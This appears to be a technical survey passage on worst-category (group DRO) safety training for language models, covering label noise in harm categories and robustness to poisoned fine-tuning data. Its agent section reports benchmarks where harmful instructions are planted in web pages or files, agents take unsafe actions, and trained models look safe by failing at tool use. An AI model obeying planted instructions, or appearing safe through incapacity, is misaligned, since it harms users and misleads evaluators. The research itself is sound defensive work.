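| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving averages of the losses | Jumps after one noisy batch | Slower reactions, above all for rare categories |
| Weight floors | A category dropping out of training | Less focus on the worst category |
| Caps on weights or corrections | One category taking over | Too little weight on a category that needs it |
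| Entropy penalty | Weights that grow without limit | Some weight always stays on easy categories |
| Sparse updates | Weight spent on easy categories | Faster collapse onto one or two categories |
| Batches with every category | Missing categories and large corrections | More repeats of rare examples |

Of these, batches that include every category look like the best place to start. In the worked example, using one example from each category per step would multiply the weights by 1.02, 1.04 and 1.09, instead of causing occasional jumps by a factor of 6. The average growth is the same. The batches need not be huge. With linear models on census and synthetic data, Soma and colleagues found that using more than 10 examples per batch improved neither the result nor the stability. Language model losses are probably noisier, though, and covering 12 harm categories takes at least 12 examples.

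Smoothing with $\rho = 0.12$ cuts the random variation in a loss estimate by about three quarters, but the estimate then lags by roughly eight measurements, or about 25 steps for a category that appears in a third of the batches. The lag can also make swings worse. If the weights still accumulate, as in the example with fraud and self-harm, reacting to old losses makes the model overshoot further.

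An entropy penalty reduces the swings more effectively because the weights in the resulting soft worst-group objective don't accumulate. In the same example with $\gamma = 5$, the model reaches $w = 0$ in about four steps and stays there. With $\gamma = 20$, the weights react so sharply that $w$ bounces between about −0.1 and 0.1. A lower $\gamma$ is more stable but focuses less on the worst category.

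Capping the correction factor $1/p_k$ removes the jumps, but also most of the extra emphasis on self-harm. With a cap of 5, a self-harm draw multiplies the category's weight by 1.57 instead of 6.05, and its average growth per step falls from 0.09 to 0.02. That is about the same as for fraud and less than the 0.03 for hate. Capping the weights themselves doesn't distort the order of the categories in this way. If no category may have more than half the weight, the objective becomes the average of the two highest losses, here 0.65. Zhang and colleagues propose such an average over the worst few groups to keep a single outlier from dominating, which could help when one harm category has unusually hard or badly labeled examples. TPO's limit on how far the weights can move from the training shares serves a similar purpose.

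The simplest sparse update divides each category's loss by the average loss, multiplies the result by the step size, and adds it to the category's weight. It then subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative weight to zero, with the number chosen so that the final weights sum to one. If fraud has a loss of 0.2, the other two categories have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 0.2, the fraud weight goes from 0.33 to 0.21, then 0.09, then zero. This is harmless if training continues to measure the fraud loss. But if training samples examples in proportion to the weights, fraud disappears from the data and nobody notices when its loss rises again.

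As a further remedy that takes almost no extra work, Fodeh and colleagues delay the reweighting until the second epoch, because early losses mostly reflect what the model hasn't yet had time to learn. In a single-epoch safety run, the equivalent would be to keep the weights equal for the first few hundred examples per category, if there are that many.

### What to log

Published weight plots offer little guidance on what is normal for harm categories. GR-DPO's plots concern countries, Prompt-GDRO's concern levels of difficulty and STaR-DRO's concern clinical codes. Chen and colleagues published none for VAA. A developer therefore has to rely on the logs from the run itself, which should include:

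- every category's weight at every update, along with its raw and smoothed loss;
- how many examples of each category the batch contained, and how many steps have passed since the last one;
- the final factor on each category's gradient, after all corrections and caps;
- the largest change in any log weight in one step;
- the effective number of categories, $\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\right)$;
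- the harmful response rate for each category and the over-refusal rate at regular checkpoints.

Fodeh and colleagues recommend the effective number as an early warning. It equals the number of categories when the weights are equal and 1 when one category has all the weight. In the sequence of six draws above, it falls from 3 to 2.1 after the first self-harm draw and to 1.3 after the second. If it never changes from its starting value, that suggests the step size is too small.

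The effective number doesn't show which category has the weight, so it can look fine during a cycle. Plotting each category's weight and loss together is more informative. In a cycle, the weight peaks well after the loss does. In the fraud example, the loss had already fallen to 0.58 when the weight reached 0.84. If the harmful response rates at the last few checkpoints rise and fall with the same timing, the choice of stopping point determines which kind of harm the model handles worst.

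## What happens when the harm category labels are wrong?

Category weights depend on how the data is labeled and grouped, which can go wrong in three ways. An annotator may put a prompt in the wrong category, such as filing a self-harm prompt under health advice. An annotator may also mark a harmful answer as the safe one. Or every label may be right, but a category is so broad that good results on most of it hide a set of prompts on which the model fails. Wrong categories usually make the worst category look better than it is, while wrong answer labels make a category look worse and lead training to give the mislabeled examples more weight.

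### Wrong categories dilute the worst one

Let $a_{jk}$ be the share of the examples labeled $j$ that truly belong to category $k$. If the misfiled examples are typical of their true categories, the loss that group DRO measures for label $j$ is

$$\tilde L_j = \sum_k a_{jk} L_k, \qquad \sum_k a_{jk} = 1.$$

Each $\tilde L_j$ is a weighted average of the true category losses $L_k$, so $\max_j \tilde L_j \le \max_k L_k$. The worst labeled loss can therefore understate the true worst loss but never exceed it. The same holds for harmful response rates, which are also averages.

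Suppose self-harm and fraud have equally many prompts, with true harmful response rates of 40% and 10%, and annotators swap 20% of the labels in each direction. The prompts labeled self-harm then have a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, and those labeled fraud have a rate of 16%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, swapping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each direction multiplies the gap by $1-2\varepsilon$. The errors also limit how well reweighting can target self-harm, because even if all the weight is on the self-harm label, a fifth of it goes to fraud prompts.

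Rare categories suffer much more. Let self-harm make up 5% of the data, again with a rate of 40%, while everything else has a rate of 10%. No self-harm prompt is misfiled, but some of the other prompts end up under self-harm:

| Share of other prompts misfiled as self-harm | Share of the self-harm label that is wrong | Observed self-harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1% | 16% | 35% |
| 5% | 49% | 25% |
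| 10% | 66% | 20% |

In the 5% row, more than 95% of all labels are correct, yet about half of the prompts in the self-harm group are mislabeled. A correctly labeled category with a true rate of 30% would look worse than self-harm and receive the larger weight. Errors in the other direction matter far less, because mislabeling 5% of the self-harm prompts into the large group would raise that group's rate only from 10% to about 10.1%.

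A developer who checks a sample of labels by hand can estimate the shares $a_{jk}$ and solve for the true rates. In the 5% row, 25.4% = 0.513 × (true rate) + 0.487 × 10%, which gives a true rate of 40%. However, dividing by 0.513 nearly doubles any sampling error in the observed rate. The correction also only helps to choose the category, since the misfiled prompts are still in it when training increases its weight.

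All of this assumes that the mislabeled prompts are typical of their category, but annotators probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous prompts. Suppose half of the self-harm prompts are plainly worded, with a harmful response rate of 10%, and half are indirect, with a rate of 70%. If annotators label half of the indirect ones as health advice, the observed self-harm rate drops from 40% to 30%. Losing the same number of prompts at random would leave it at about 40%. VAA's small loss from a 10% label swap is therefore only mildly reassuring, because random swaps do less damage than systematic confusion.

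Results from outside safety are consistent with this. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that its method's worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as fewer than 10% of the group labels were random. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO and similar methods with labels from an automatic tool, whose mistakes need not be random. The methods generally scored lower than with true labels. There were exceptions, but the validation sets had only two examples per minority group, so luck in choosing the model could explain some of them.

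### Wrong answer labels attract weight

Suppose training has given the correctly labeled pairs in two categories a scaled DPO margin of 4, so the model clearly prefers the safe answers. A correct pair then has a loss of 0.018, and a pair with its answers reversed has a loss of 4.018. If one category has no reversed pairs and the other has 10%, their average losses are 0.018 and 0.418. The model is equally safe on both, but with equal starting weights, a step size of 0.5 and unchanged losses, the category with the errors would have 98% of the weight after 20 updates.

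The gradients make this worse because, at a margin of 4, a reversed pair's gradient is about 55 times as large as a correct pair's. The 10% of pairs that are reversed therefore have a combined gradient about six times that of the other 90%. Extra weight on this category pushes the model toward harmful answers until the margin falls to about 2.2.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem when a target answer is harmful. The model learns from the rest of the data not to write such answers, so the loss on the harmful answer stays high until the model memorizes it. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) shows an example from Anthropic's published red-teaming data of harmful content that annotators had marked as harmless.

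Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested the effect of wrong labels on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They compared average-loss training with two methods that concentrate on the individual examples with the highest losses. On the original data, both methods were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Both became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got slightly worse, while the other two methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

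Named categories give some protection against isolated errors, because one wrong answer among 500 barely changes a category's average. They don't help when errors cluster in one category, which probably happens where annotators find it hard to say what a safe answer is.

### How reliable are harm labels?

Few published figures measure whether annotators choose the right category. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels, and its predicted categories exactly matched the labels for 71.3% of question-answer pairs. This is a strict test, since missing one category out of 19 counts as a failure. The classifier was 93% accurate at judging whether a pair was safe. Still, they attribute its weaker results on some categories to overlap between categories and human bias, and say that their annotators labeled some pairs inconsistently.

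Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured disagreement category by category. They wrote a long rulebook for each of three categories (the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines) and gave the same rulebooks to three people and to three language models from different companies. The labelers had to decide whether a conversation showed an intent to cause that kind of harm. The table shows how many of every 1,000 conversations failed to get a unanimous answer:

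| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |

Nonviolent crime covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, and the annotators often put these conversations in a neighboring category such as financial harm, so the confusion is systematic rather than random. Labels also depend on the definition used. When one model applied different published definitions of nonviolent crime, or the researchers' own, the labels differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 3 to 20 for hate speech. Two teams could therefore train on a category with the same name and protect against rather different things.

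Long rulebooks reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with paragraph-length definitions. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because models can make the same mistake, although using models from different companies makes this less likely.

Most other studies consider only whether something is harmful, so their results concern errors in the answer labels rather than the category labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites 81.68% agreement on the safety label in *BeaverTails* (2023), a widely used set of question-answer pairs. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models to label BeaverTails pairs, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the sample.

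High agreement can be misleading when most examples are harmless. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people gave the same label to 92.57% of 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.664. The counts also imply that both people marked 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked as harmful. This 54% overlap is more relevant to safety training than the overall agreement rate.

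Reliability also differs between categories, which could change which one looks worst:

- *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, found an average kappa of 0.31 for whether a response was harmful. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity, at 0.09.
- In *IndicSafe* (2026), the kappa between GPT-4o and human reviewers was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.
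- *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated judges and found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66. Each judge was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others, so changing the judge could change the worst category even if the model stayed the same.

Relabeling can help a little. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55), but replacing the original labels with the combined human labels raised a classifier's average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811.

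### Prompts that fit several categories

Some apparent labeling errors come from forcing a single label on a prompt that deserves two. A request for help breaking into a clinic's records and publishing them is both cybercrime and a breach of privacy. In Ji and colleagues' data, these two categories have a correlation of 0.36, as do insults and discrimination. If annotators have to pick one category, they will choose different ones, and their disagreement will look like label noise.

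The group DRO objective still works when categories overlap. A prompt with two labels counts in both averages, so its loss has a total weight of $q_j/N_j + q_k/N_k$, where $N_j$ and $N_k$ are the numbers of examples in the two categories. The code must update both $q_j$ and $q_k$ whenever the prompt comes up. The drawback is that these prompts are counted twice. If two of 12 categories contain almost the same prompts, equal starting weights give those prompts a sixth of the total. A wrong answer label on a prompt in two categories also raises the loss of both.

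Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category is a better way to get such labels than asking which category fits best. Berlin and Swanda's language models answered separate questions, so they didn't have to choose between neighboring categories.

### Training against every plausible relabeling

A developer who knows roughly how often the labels are wrong can train against the worst case consistent with that error rate. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives two ways to do this for classifiers that must meet a fairness limit in every group despite unreliable group labels.

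They start with a bound. The total variation distance $\gamma_j$ between two sets of examples is the share of one that would have to change to turn it into the other. Applied to harmful responses, the result is

$$h_j \le \tilde h_j + \gamma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the true rate in category $j$ and $\tilde h_j$ is the rate for its label. In the example with equal categories and 20% swapped, the true self-harm rate can be at most 34% + 20% = 54%. It is actually 40%.

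The distance is hard to measure, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the share of a group's true members that are mislabeled. This is valid only if the errors leave the group's size unchanged, which they don't in the rare-category example. Every self-harm prompt is labeled correctly, so the method gives a distance of zero and a limit of 25%, well below the true rate of 40%. The actual distance is about 0.49, because wrongly included prompts nearly double the size of the labeled group. Anyone using this method for a rare harm has to check how many prompts are wrongly included in the group, as well as how many are wrongly left out.

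Their first method requires the model to meet its limit for every group within distance $\gamma_j$ of the labeled one. Only a model with no failures in the data can then meet a strict safety limit. With $\gamma_j = 0.2$, the adversary can fill a fifth of the category with the model's failures from anywhere in the data, so even one failure raises the worst-case rate to at least 20%, which would break a limit of 5%.

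The second method also uses a small set of examples with both true and noisy labels to estimate how often examples with each noisy label belong to each true group. The adversary can then choose which examples are mislabeled, but its choices must match those frequencies. In the equal-sized example, the adversary would assign every harmful response under either label to self-harm if the frequencies allow it, which gives a worst case of 50%. In the rare-category example, the worst case is also about 50%, compared with 74% for the first method.

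Wang and colleagues tested both robust methods on census and credit data, with three groups and 10% to 50% of the group labels randomly changed. Ordinary constrained training met the limits for the noisy groups but violated them for the true groups, and the violations grew with the noise. Both robust methods met the true limits on average at every noise level but made more classification errors, though the second method made fewer than the first. The experiments used small classifiers and random noise, and the practical version of the second method lacks the ideal version's convergence guarantee.

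*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) extends the idea to data in which some examples have no group label. Its adversary tends to assign high-loss examples to small groups that already have a large weight. If those examples have a high loss because someone marked the wrong answer as safe, the method will give them a large weight too.

### Soft category membership

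Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let an example belong partly to several groups. A classifier trained on a small labeled set estimates the probability $p_{ik}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $k$, and the group's loss becomes

$$L_k^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i p_{ik}}.$$

They also add the correction for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, using $\sum_i p_{ik}$ as the group's size. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO.

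The fairest test of the idea compares soft and hard labels from the same source. The table shows worst-group accuracy on two image datasets:

| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all validation labels | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Classifier, 5% of those labels | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
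| Semi-supervised, all validation labels | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| No group labels | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels helped by 1 to 3 points in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. With all the validation labels, they matched group DRO trained on the true group of every example (90.7% and 88.7%).

Soft membership doesn't undo dilution, though. In the example with two equal categories and 20% of labels swapped, a developer who knows only that each label is 80% reliable might give every prompt a membership of 0.8 in its labeled category and 0.2 in the other. This shrinks the observed gap from 18 points to 10.8. The method needs a classifier that assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 to clear prompts and intermediate probabilities to ambiguous ones. With such a classifier, a self-harm prompt assigned a 0.4 probability of self-harm still counts somewhat toward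 that category, whereas a hard label would remove it entirely.

### Discarding the highest losses

Soft membership does not address harmful answers marked as safe. To handle these errors, Zhai and colleagues propose ignoring the highest losses. They start from conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, which can be computed without group labels. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest category, CVaR is at least as high as the worst category's loss, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on that loss.

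Their method, DORO, changes one thing. In each batch it drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and then applies CVaR to the rest. Worst-group accuracy improved on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The confidence intervals on the last two datasets extend about 2 to 4 points on each side, and DORO had an extra setting to tune. Zhai and colleagues also chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They say that choosing a model without these labels is very hard, and none of the alternatives they tried was satisfactory. So a method that trains without category labels still needs some labeled data for validation.

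DORO treats the highest-loss examples as errors, but in safety data they may be the failures that matter most. If self-harm has 5% of the examples and the highest losses, setting $\epsilon$ to 5% could remove the whole category from training. On CelebA the best value was 0.5%, and worst-group accuracy fell when $\epsilon$ was much larger. Trimming a small share within each category would at least keep every category in training. Zhai and colleagues say that their idea could extend to group DRO, but they didn't test this.

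A gentler option is to reduce the influence of high-loss examples without dropping them. *CompassDPO* (2026) does this for DPO by softly limiting how much the highest-loss pairs contribute, and it also reduces updates that conflict with what the model has learned so far. It reports more robust results than ordinary DPO on Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, especially after deliberate label flips.

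A small set of carefully checked examples can distinguish wrong labels from hard examples, which losses alone can't do. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by how much they help on such a set, and it gave almost all the mislabeled minority examples a weight near zero. The checked set can be small, but its labels need to be accurate. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), about 60 reference images were enough for 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With the full reference set, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of its class labels were wrong.

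### Finding the failures inside a broad category

Suppose 90% of cybercrime prompts have a harmful response rate of 5%, while the remaining 10%, all about ransomware, have a rate of 50%. The rate for the whole category is 9.5%. If fraud has a rate of 12%, a method that trains on the worst category will train on fraud rather than ransomware. Wrong labels can hide a high rate through the same averaging, but here every label is correct, so relabeling prompts within the existing taxonomy can't fix the problem.

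Splitting cybercrime into narrower categories would help if the developer knew where to split, and if enough examples remained in each part. Otherwise the model's own errors can suggest the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model on the average loss, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) uses a first model to infer groups and then runs group DRO on them. Ghosal and Li list these worst-group accuracies:

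| Dataset | Average loss | JTT | EIIL | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.2% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| CivilComments | 58.4% | 69.3% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The gains look large partly because the average-loss models are weak. Idrissi and colleagues tuned theirs better and came within 1.5 points of JTT on both image datasets. JTT and EIIL also used true group labels on the validation set. *ProME* (2026), a newer method of this kind, is designed to choose its groups and its final model to suit the predictor that will be deployed.

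For a language model, the equivalent first step is to generate answers to the training prompts and collect the harmful ones. VAA's "vulnerable" group comes from a similar procedure. A person or a clustering method could then look for a common theme, such as ransomware, and make it a new category. The human check matters because the list of the model's errors also includes prompts that the judge or an annotator got wrong. A group inferred from past errors also may not match the next model's failures.

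### Limiting how many examples get worse

If category labels are unreliable, a developer could set them aside and control the worst individual examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this for a model that is already safety-trained and has to learn a new task. For each safety example $i$, they measure how much the loss has risen since the new training began:

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) + \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

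where $\theta_0$ are the parameters at the start. A chance constraint then limits the share of examples that get worse by more than $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Comparing each example's loss with its starting value removes most of the effect of varied safe answers, much as excess loss does for categories.

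An indicator has no useful gradient, so the experiments replace it with the larger quantity $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0)$. With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005.$$

In practice, the method limits an average in which improvements on some examples can't cancel damage to others. At each step, it computes the ordinary update for the new task and checks whether that update would bring the model too close to the limit. If so, it makes the smallest correction to the update that prevents this. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

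Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs marked safe, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples of a new task, half of them replaced by harmful pairs. They measured harmful response rates on 700 new prompts. The table averages three tasks and includes SafeLoRA, the strongest of the other defenses on this measure, which adjusts the model after fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | After safety training | Plain fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
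|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.4% | 51.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 90.6% | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The chance constraint kept each model about as safe as it was before the new task, even though the data was very heavily poisoned. SafeLoRA limited harm about as well but learned less. On math problems, the Qwen-3.5-4B model's accuracy was 26.7% with the chance constraint and 13.5% with SafeLoRA, compared with 63.3% for plain fine-tuning.

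The evidence for controlling the tail specifically is weaker. The main comparison doesn't include a version that limits the plain average, so it can't show how much the chance constraint adds. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the harm scores was 0.82 to 0.86 with the constraint, higher than the 0.78 after safety training.

The constraint also ignores categories. If self-harm makes up 5% of the safety examples, allowing 5% of the safety examples to get worse could let every self-harm example get worse. Allowing 1% could still let a fifth of them get worse. Separate limits for each category would prevent this but would require category labels.

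Wrong labels on the answers still do damage, although Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test for it. If annotators have marked a harmful answer as safe, the constraint trains the model to keep giving it. Any training that makes the answer less likely raises $\Delta_i$, counts as a safety failure and triggers a correction back toward the harmful answer. Suppose 2% of the 5,000 examples are mislabeled like this and their answers become 22% less likely, a rise in loss of 0.25. Those 100 examples are enough to use up the whole allowance of 0.005. Replacing the ramp with an exponential would make the constraint even more sensitive to these errors. With $\beta = 10$, an example whose loss has risen by 0.5 would get about 55 times the weight of one whose loss has risen by 0.1, whereas the ramp gives them equal weight.

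In these experiments the poisoned data made harmful answers more likely, so the problem may not have come up during fine-tuning. But the "After safety training" column gives reason to doubt the safety data, because training on pairs marked safe raised the harmful response rate by 11 points on Qwen-3.5-9B and by 23 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, or the answers may have taught the models weaker safety habits than they already had. In either case, the constraint then preserved the less safe behavior.

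## Does worst-category training make tool-using agents act more safely?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a tool-using agent on its worst harm category. An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by reading files, sending messages or making payments, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. The closest studies train on averages, or penalize the worst of several objectives within one task. Group DRO is harder to apply to agents, partly because scenarios are scarce and partly because an agent can look safe by failing at its tasks.

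### Acting safely without refusing

The safe action rate is the share of risky scenarios in which the agent avoids the harmful action, whether or not it refuses the task. In a smart-home scenario adapted from *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a user wants the devices in a house switched off, and the list that the agent retrieves contains lamps, a refrigerator and a security camera. Switching everything off is unsafe. The agent could switch off only the lamps, ask the user to confirm the camera, stop after reading the list and explain the problem, or refuse the whole task, which leaves the lamps on. All four responses count toward the safe action rate, but only the last counts toward the refusal rate.

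Agents can also refuse too late. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) checks all of an agent's messages for refusals because some agents refuse only after running several tools.

Shang and colleagues stopped 20 models at the point of decision in 1,249 scenarios. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely 5–7% of the time and rarely refused. When there was no safe way, they acted unsafely 27–40% of the time, and their most common response was to propose an alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but differed in safety, so refusal rates alone would not have shown the difference. Small gaps between models mean little here because the panel of AI judges agreed with human labels on whether an action was safe in only 66 of 84 cases.

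### How much safety varies between kinds of harm

AgentHarm has 11 harm categories, each with ten openly malicious tasks, and every task has four versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that harm scores and refusals varied by category, and that models refused less often as agents than as chatbots. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of similar requests that needed only a written answer. A category that looks safe in conversation may therefore be less safe once the model has tools.

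Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, provide a much larger sample, with 250 scenarios in each of eight categories. The table shows how often agents behaved safely:

| Risk category | Average of 16 agents | Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading unsafe information | 15.6% | 35.6% | 12.4% |
| Breaking laws or ethical norms | 28.0% | 56.8% | 28.8% |
| Disrupting a service | 30.6% | 43.2% | 35.2% |
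| Leaking sensitive data | 33.7% | 60.4% | 44.4% |
| Physical harm | 35.7% | 61.6% | 53.2% |
| Harmful or vulnerable code | 37.1% | 60.0% | 35.6% |
| Property loss | 37.7% | 60.4% | 48.4% |
| Producing unsafe text without tools | 87.0% | 100.0% | 95.6% |

The last category involves no tools. Without it, the gap between the best and worst averages is 22 points, too large to be chance with 250 scenarios per category. Spreading unsafe information was the worst category for 15 of the 16 agents. The agents often posted or emailed information without checking it, so the low score may reflect this one failure more than a general weakness in handling misinformation.

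These models are now old. Recent benchmarks test stronger ones, but their most informative breakdowns often group results by something other than the kind of harm. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in 328 office tasks, covering nine kinds of harm. They ran models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four agent programs, and 68.0% of the 6,560 runs were unsafe. For the same kind of harm, the agents behaved differently depending on how the instructions reached them, such as through a web page or an uploaded file.

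Shang and colleagues group scenarios by what makes them risky. In scenarios with no safe way to fulfill the request, the rate of unsafe actions averaged 60% when the change to the scenario concerned oversight and 38% when it concerned how harmful the output was. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe. The 22-point gap between oversight and harmfulness changes is about as wide as the gap between Agent-SafetyBench's tool-using categories, so harm categories may not be the best groups for training agents.

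### Few scenarios, many repeats

Agent scenarios take a lot of work to build because each needs tools, data and a way to check what happened. *Workerville* (2026) has 210 tasks in 12 categories, two of which have only 4 and 7 tasks. In *PASTABench* (2026), two broad categories hold more than half the samples, while some subcategories have 16 or 27. The safety training set in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) is smaller still, with 36 examples from 21 tasks. But not all datasets are small, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists one fine-tuning dataset, ToolSafety, with 14,290 tasks.

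Suppose a developer has eight categories of 25 scenarios and draws 1,000 training examples. With equal shares, each scenario appears five times. If group DRO puts half the weight on misinformation, each misinformation scenario appears 20 times and every other scenario about three times. The agent may learn that a particular news item is false without learning to check the news. Its training loss on misinformation then falls and group DRO shifts weight to other categories, although the agent would still fail on new misinformation cases. As in the image experiments, regularization or early stopping would matter. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem somewhat, since the agent writes a new response each time, but the scenarios still repeat.

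### One decisive step in a long trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Its average loss can hide a high loss on the one tool call that determines whether the agent acts safely, just as the average over a long refusal can hide a high loss on the first token, which matters most. Suppose the agent should write 1,500 tokens, 30 of which make up the decisive call. If the routine tokens have a loss of 0.30 and the decisive ones 2.0, the average is 0.334. If the agent learns the safe call and the loss on those 30 tokens falls to 0.2, the average only falls to 0.298. A category with a loss of 0.40 on every token would have a higher average loss than this one, before or after that improvement, even if the agent always acted safely in it.

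If the loss also counted the text that tools return, the decisive call would make up even less of it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that excludes this text from the gradient. A developer could set the category weights using the loss on the decisive step alone. Shang and colleagues mark the step where a risk first appears and, in some scenarios, the step just before the harmful action, so a developer might measure the loss at those steps.

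Reinforcement learning can instead base the category weights on the rate of unsafe actions, but a single reward for the whole trajectory gives every step the same credit or blame. If an agent correctly looks up an account and then pays the wrong person, training discourages both the lookup and the payment, and does so more strongly when the category has a larger weight.

### A category's weight is partly a tool's weight

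Suppose 20 of the 25 misinformation scenarios use a tool for posting online, and only 5 of the other 175 do. That tool appears in 12.5% of the training examples when all scenarios have equal weight, and in 41% when misinformation gets half the weight. If the safe choice in those scenarios is usually not to post, the easiest rule for the model to learn is never to use the tool.

Harmless tasks that use the same tools would counteract this. AgentHarm has a harmless counterpart for every harmful task, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport instead of ordering a fake one. The developer also needs several tools and settings within each category. *SABER* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, SafeToolBench, scenarios with several agents had higher risk scores than single-agent ones in every category. A category can therefore look worse just because more of its scenarios involve several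 agents.

### Agents that look safe because they fail

AgentHarm's harm score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can score low by refusing the task or by failing at it. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 7.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5%, largely because Gemini was worse at completing the tasks. Gemini refused less often than Claude (75.5% of the time against 85.2%), but on tasks that the models didn't refuse, it scored 29.3% and Claude scored 91.0%.

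Training can also make a model look safer by leaving it unable to use tools. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash with DPO and got the lowest average risk score in its comparison, 6.9%. But the model scored 0% on a test of ordinary tool use because it mostly repeated text or failed to call tools.

This can make group DRO focus on the wrong category. Suppose an agent can carry out 30% of its payment tasks and 90% of its email tasks, and does harm in 60% of the payment tasks it carries out and 25% of the email tasks. If it does no harm in the tasks it fails, its overall harm rates are 18% for payments and 22.5% for email. Training would concentrate on email, and the harm rate for payments could rise as the agent became more capable.

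Several recent benchmarks try to separate safety from inability:

- *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports a safe success rate, the share of tasks that a coding agent completes without the harmful outcome. It also reports harmful outcomes as a share of completed tasks.
- *OSGuard* (2026) adds risks to tasks that the agent can already complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.8% of the risky versions unsafely.
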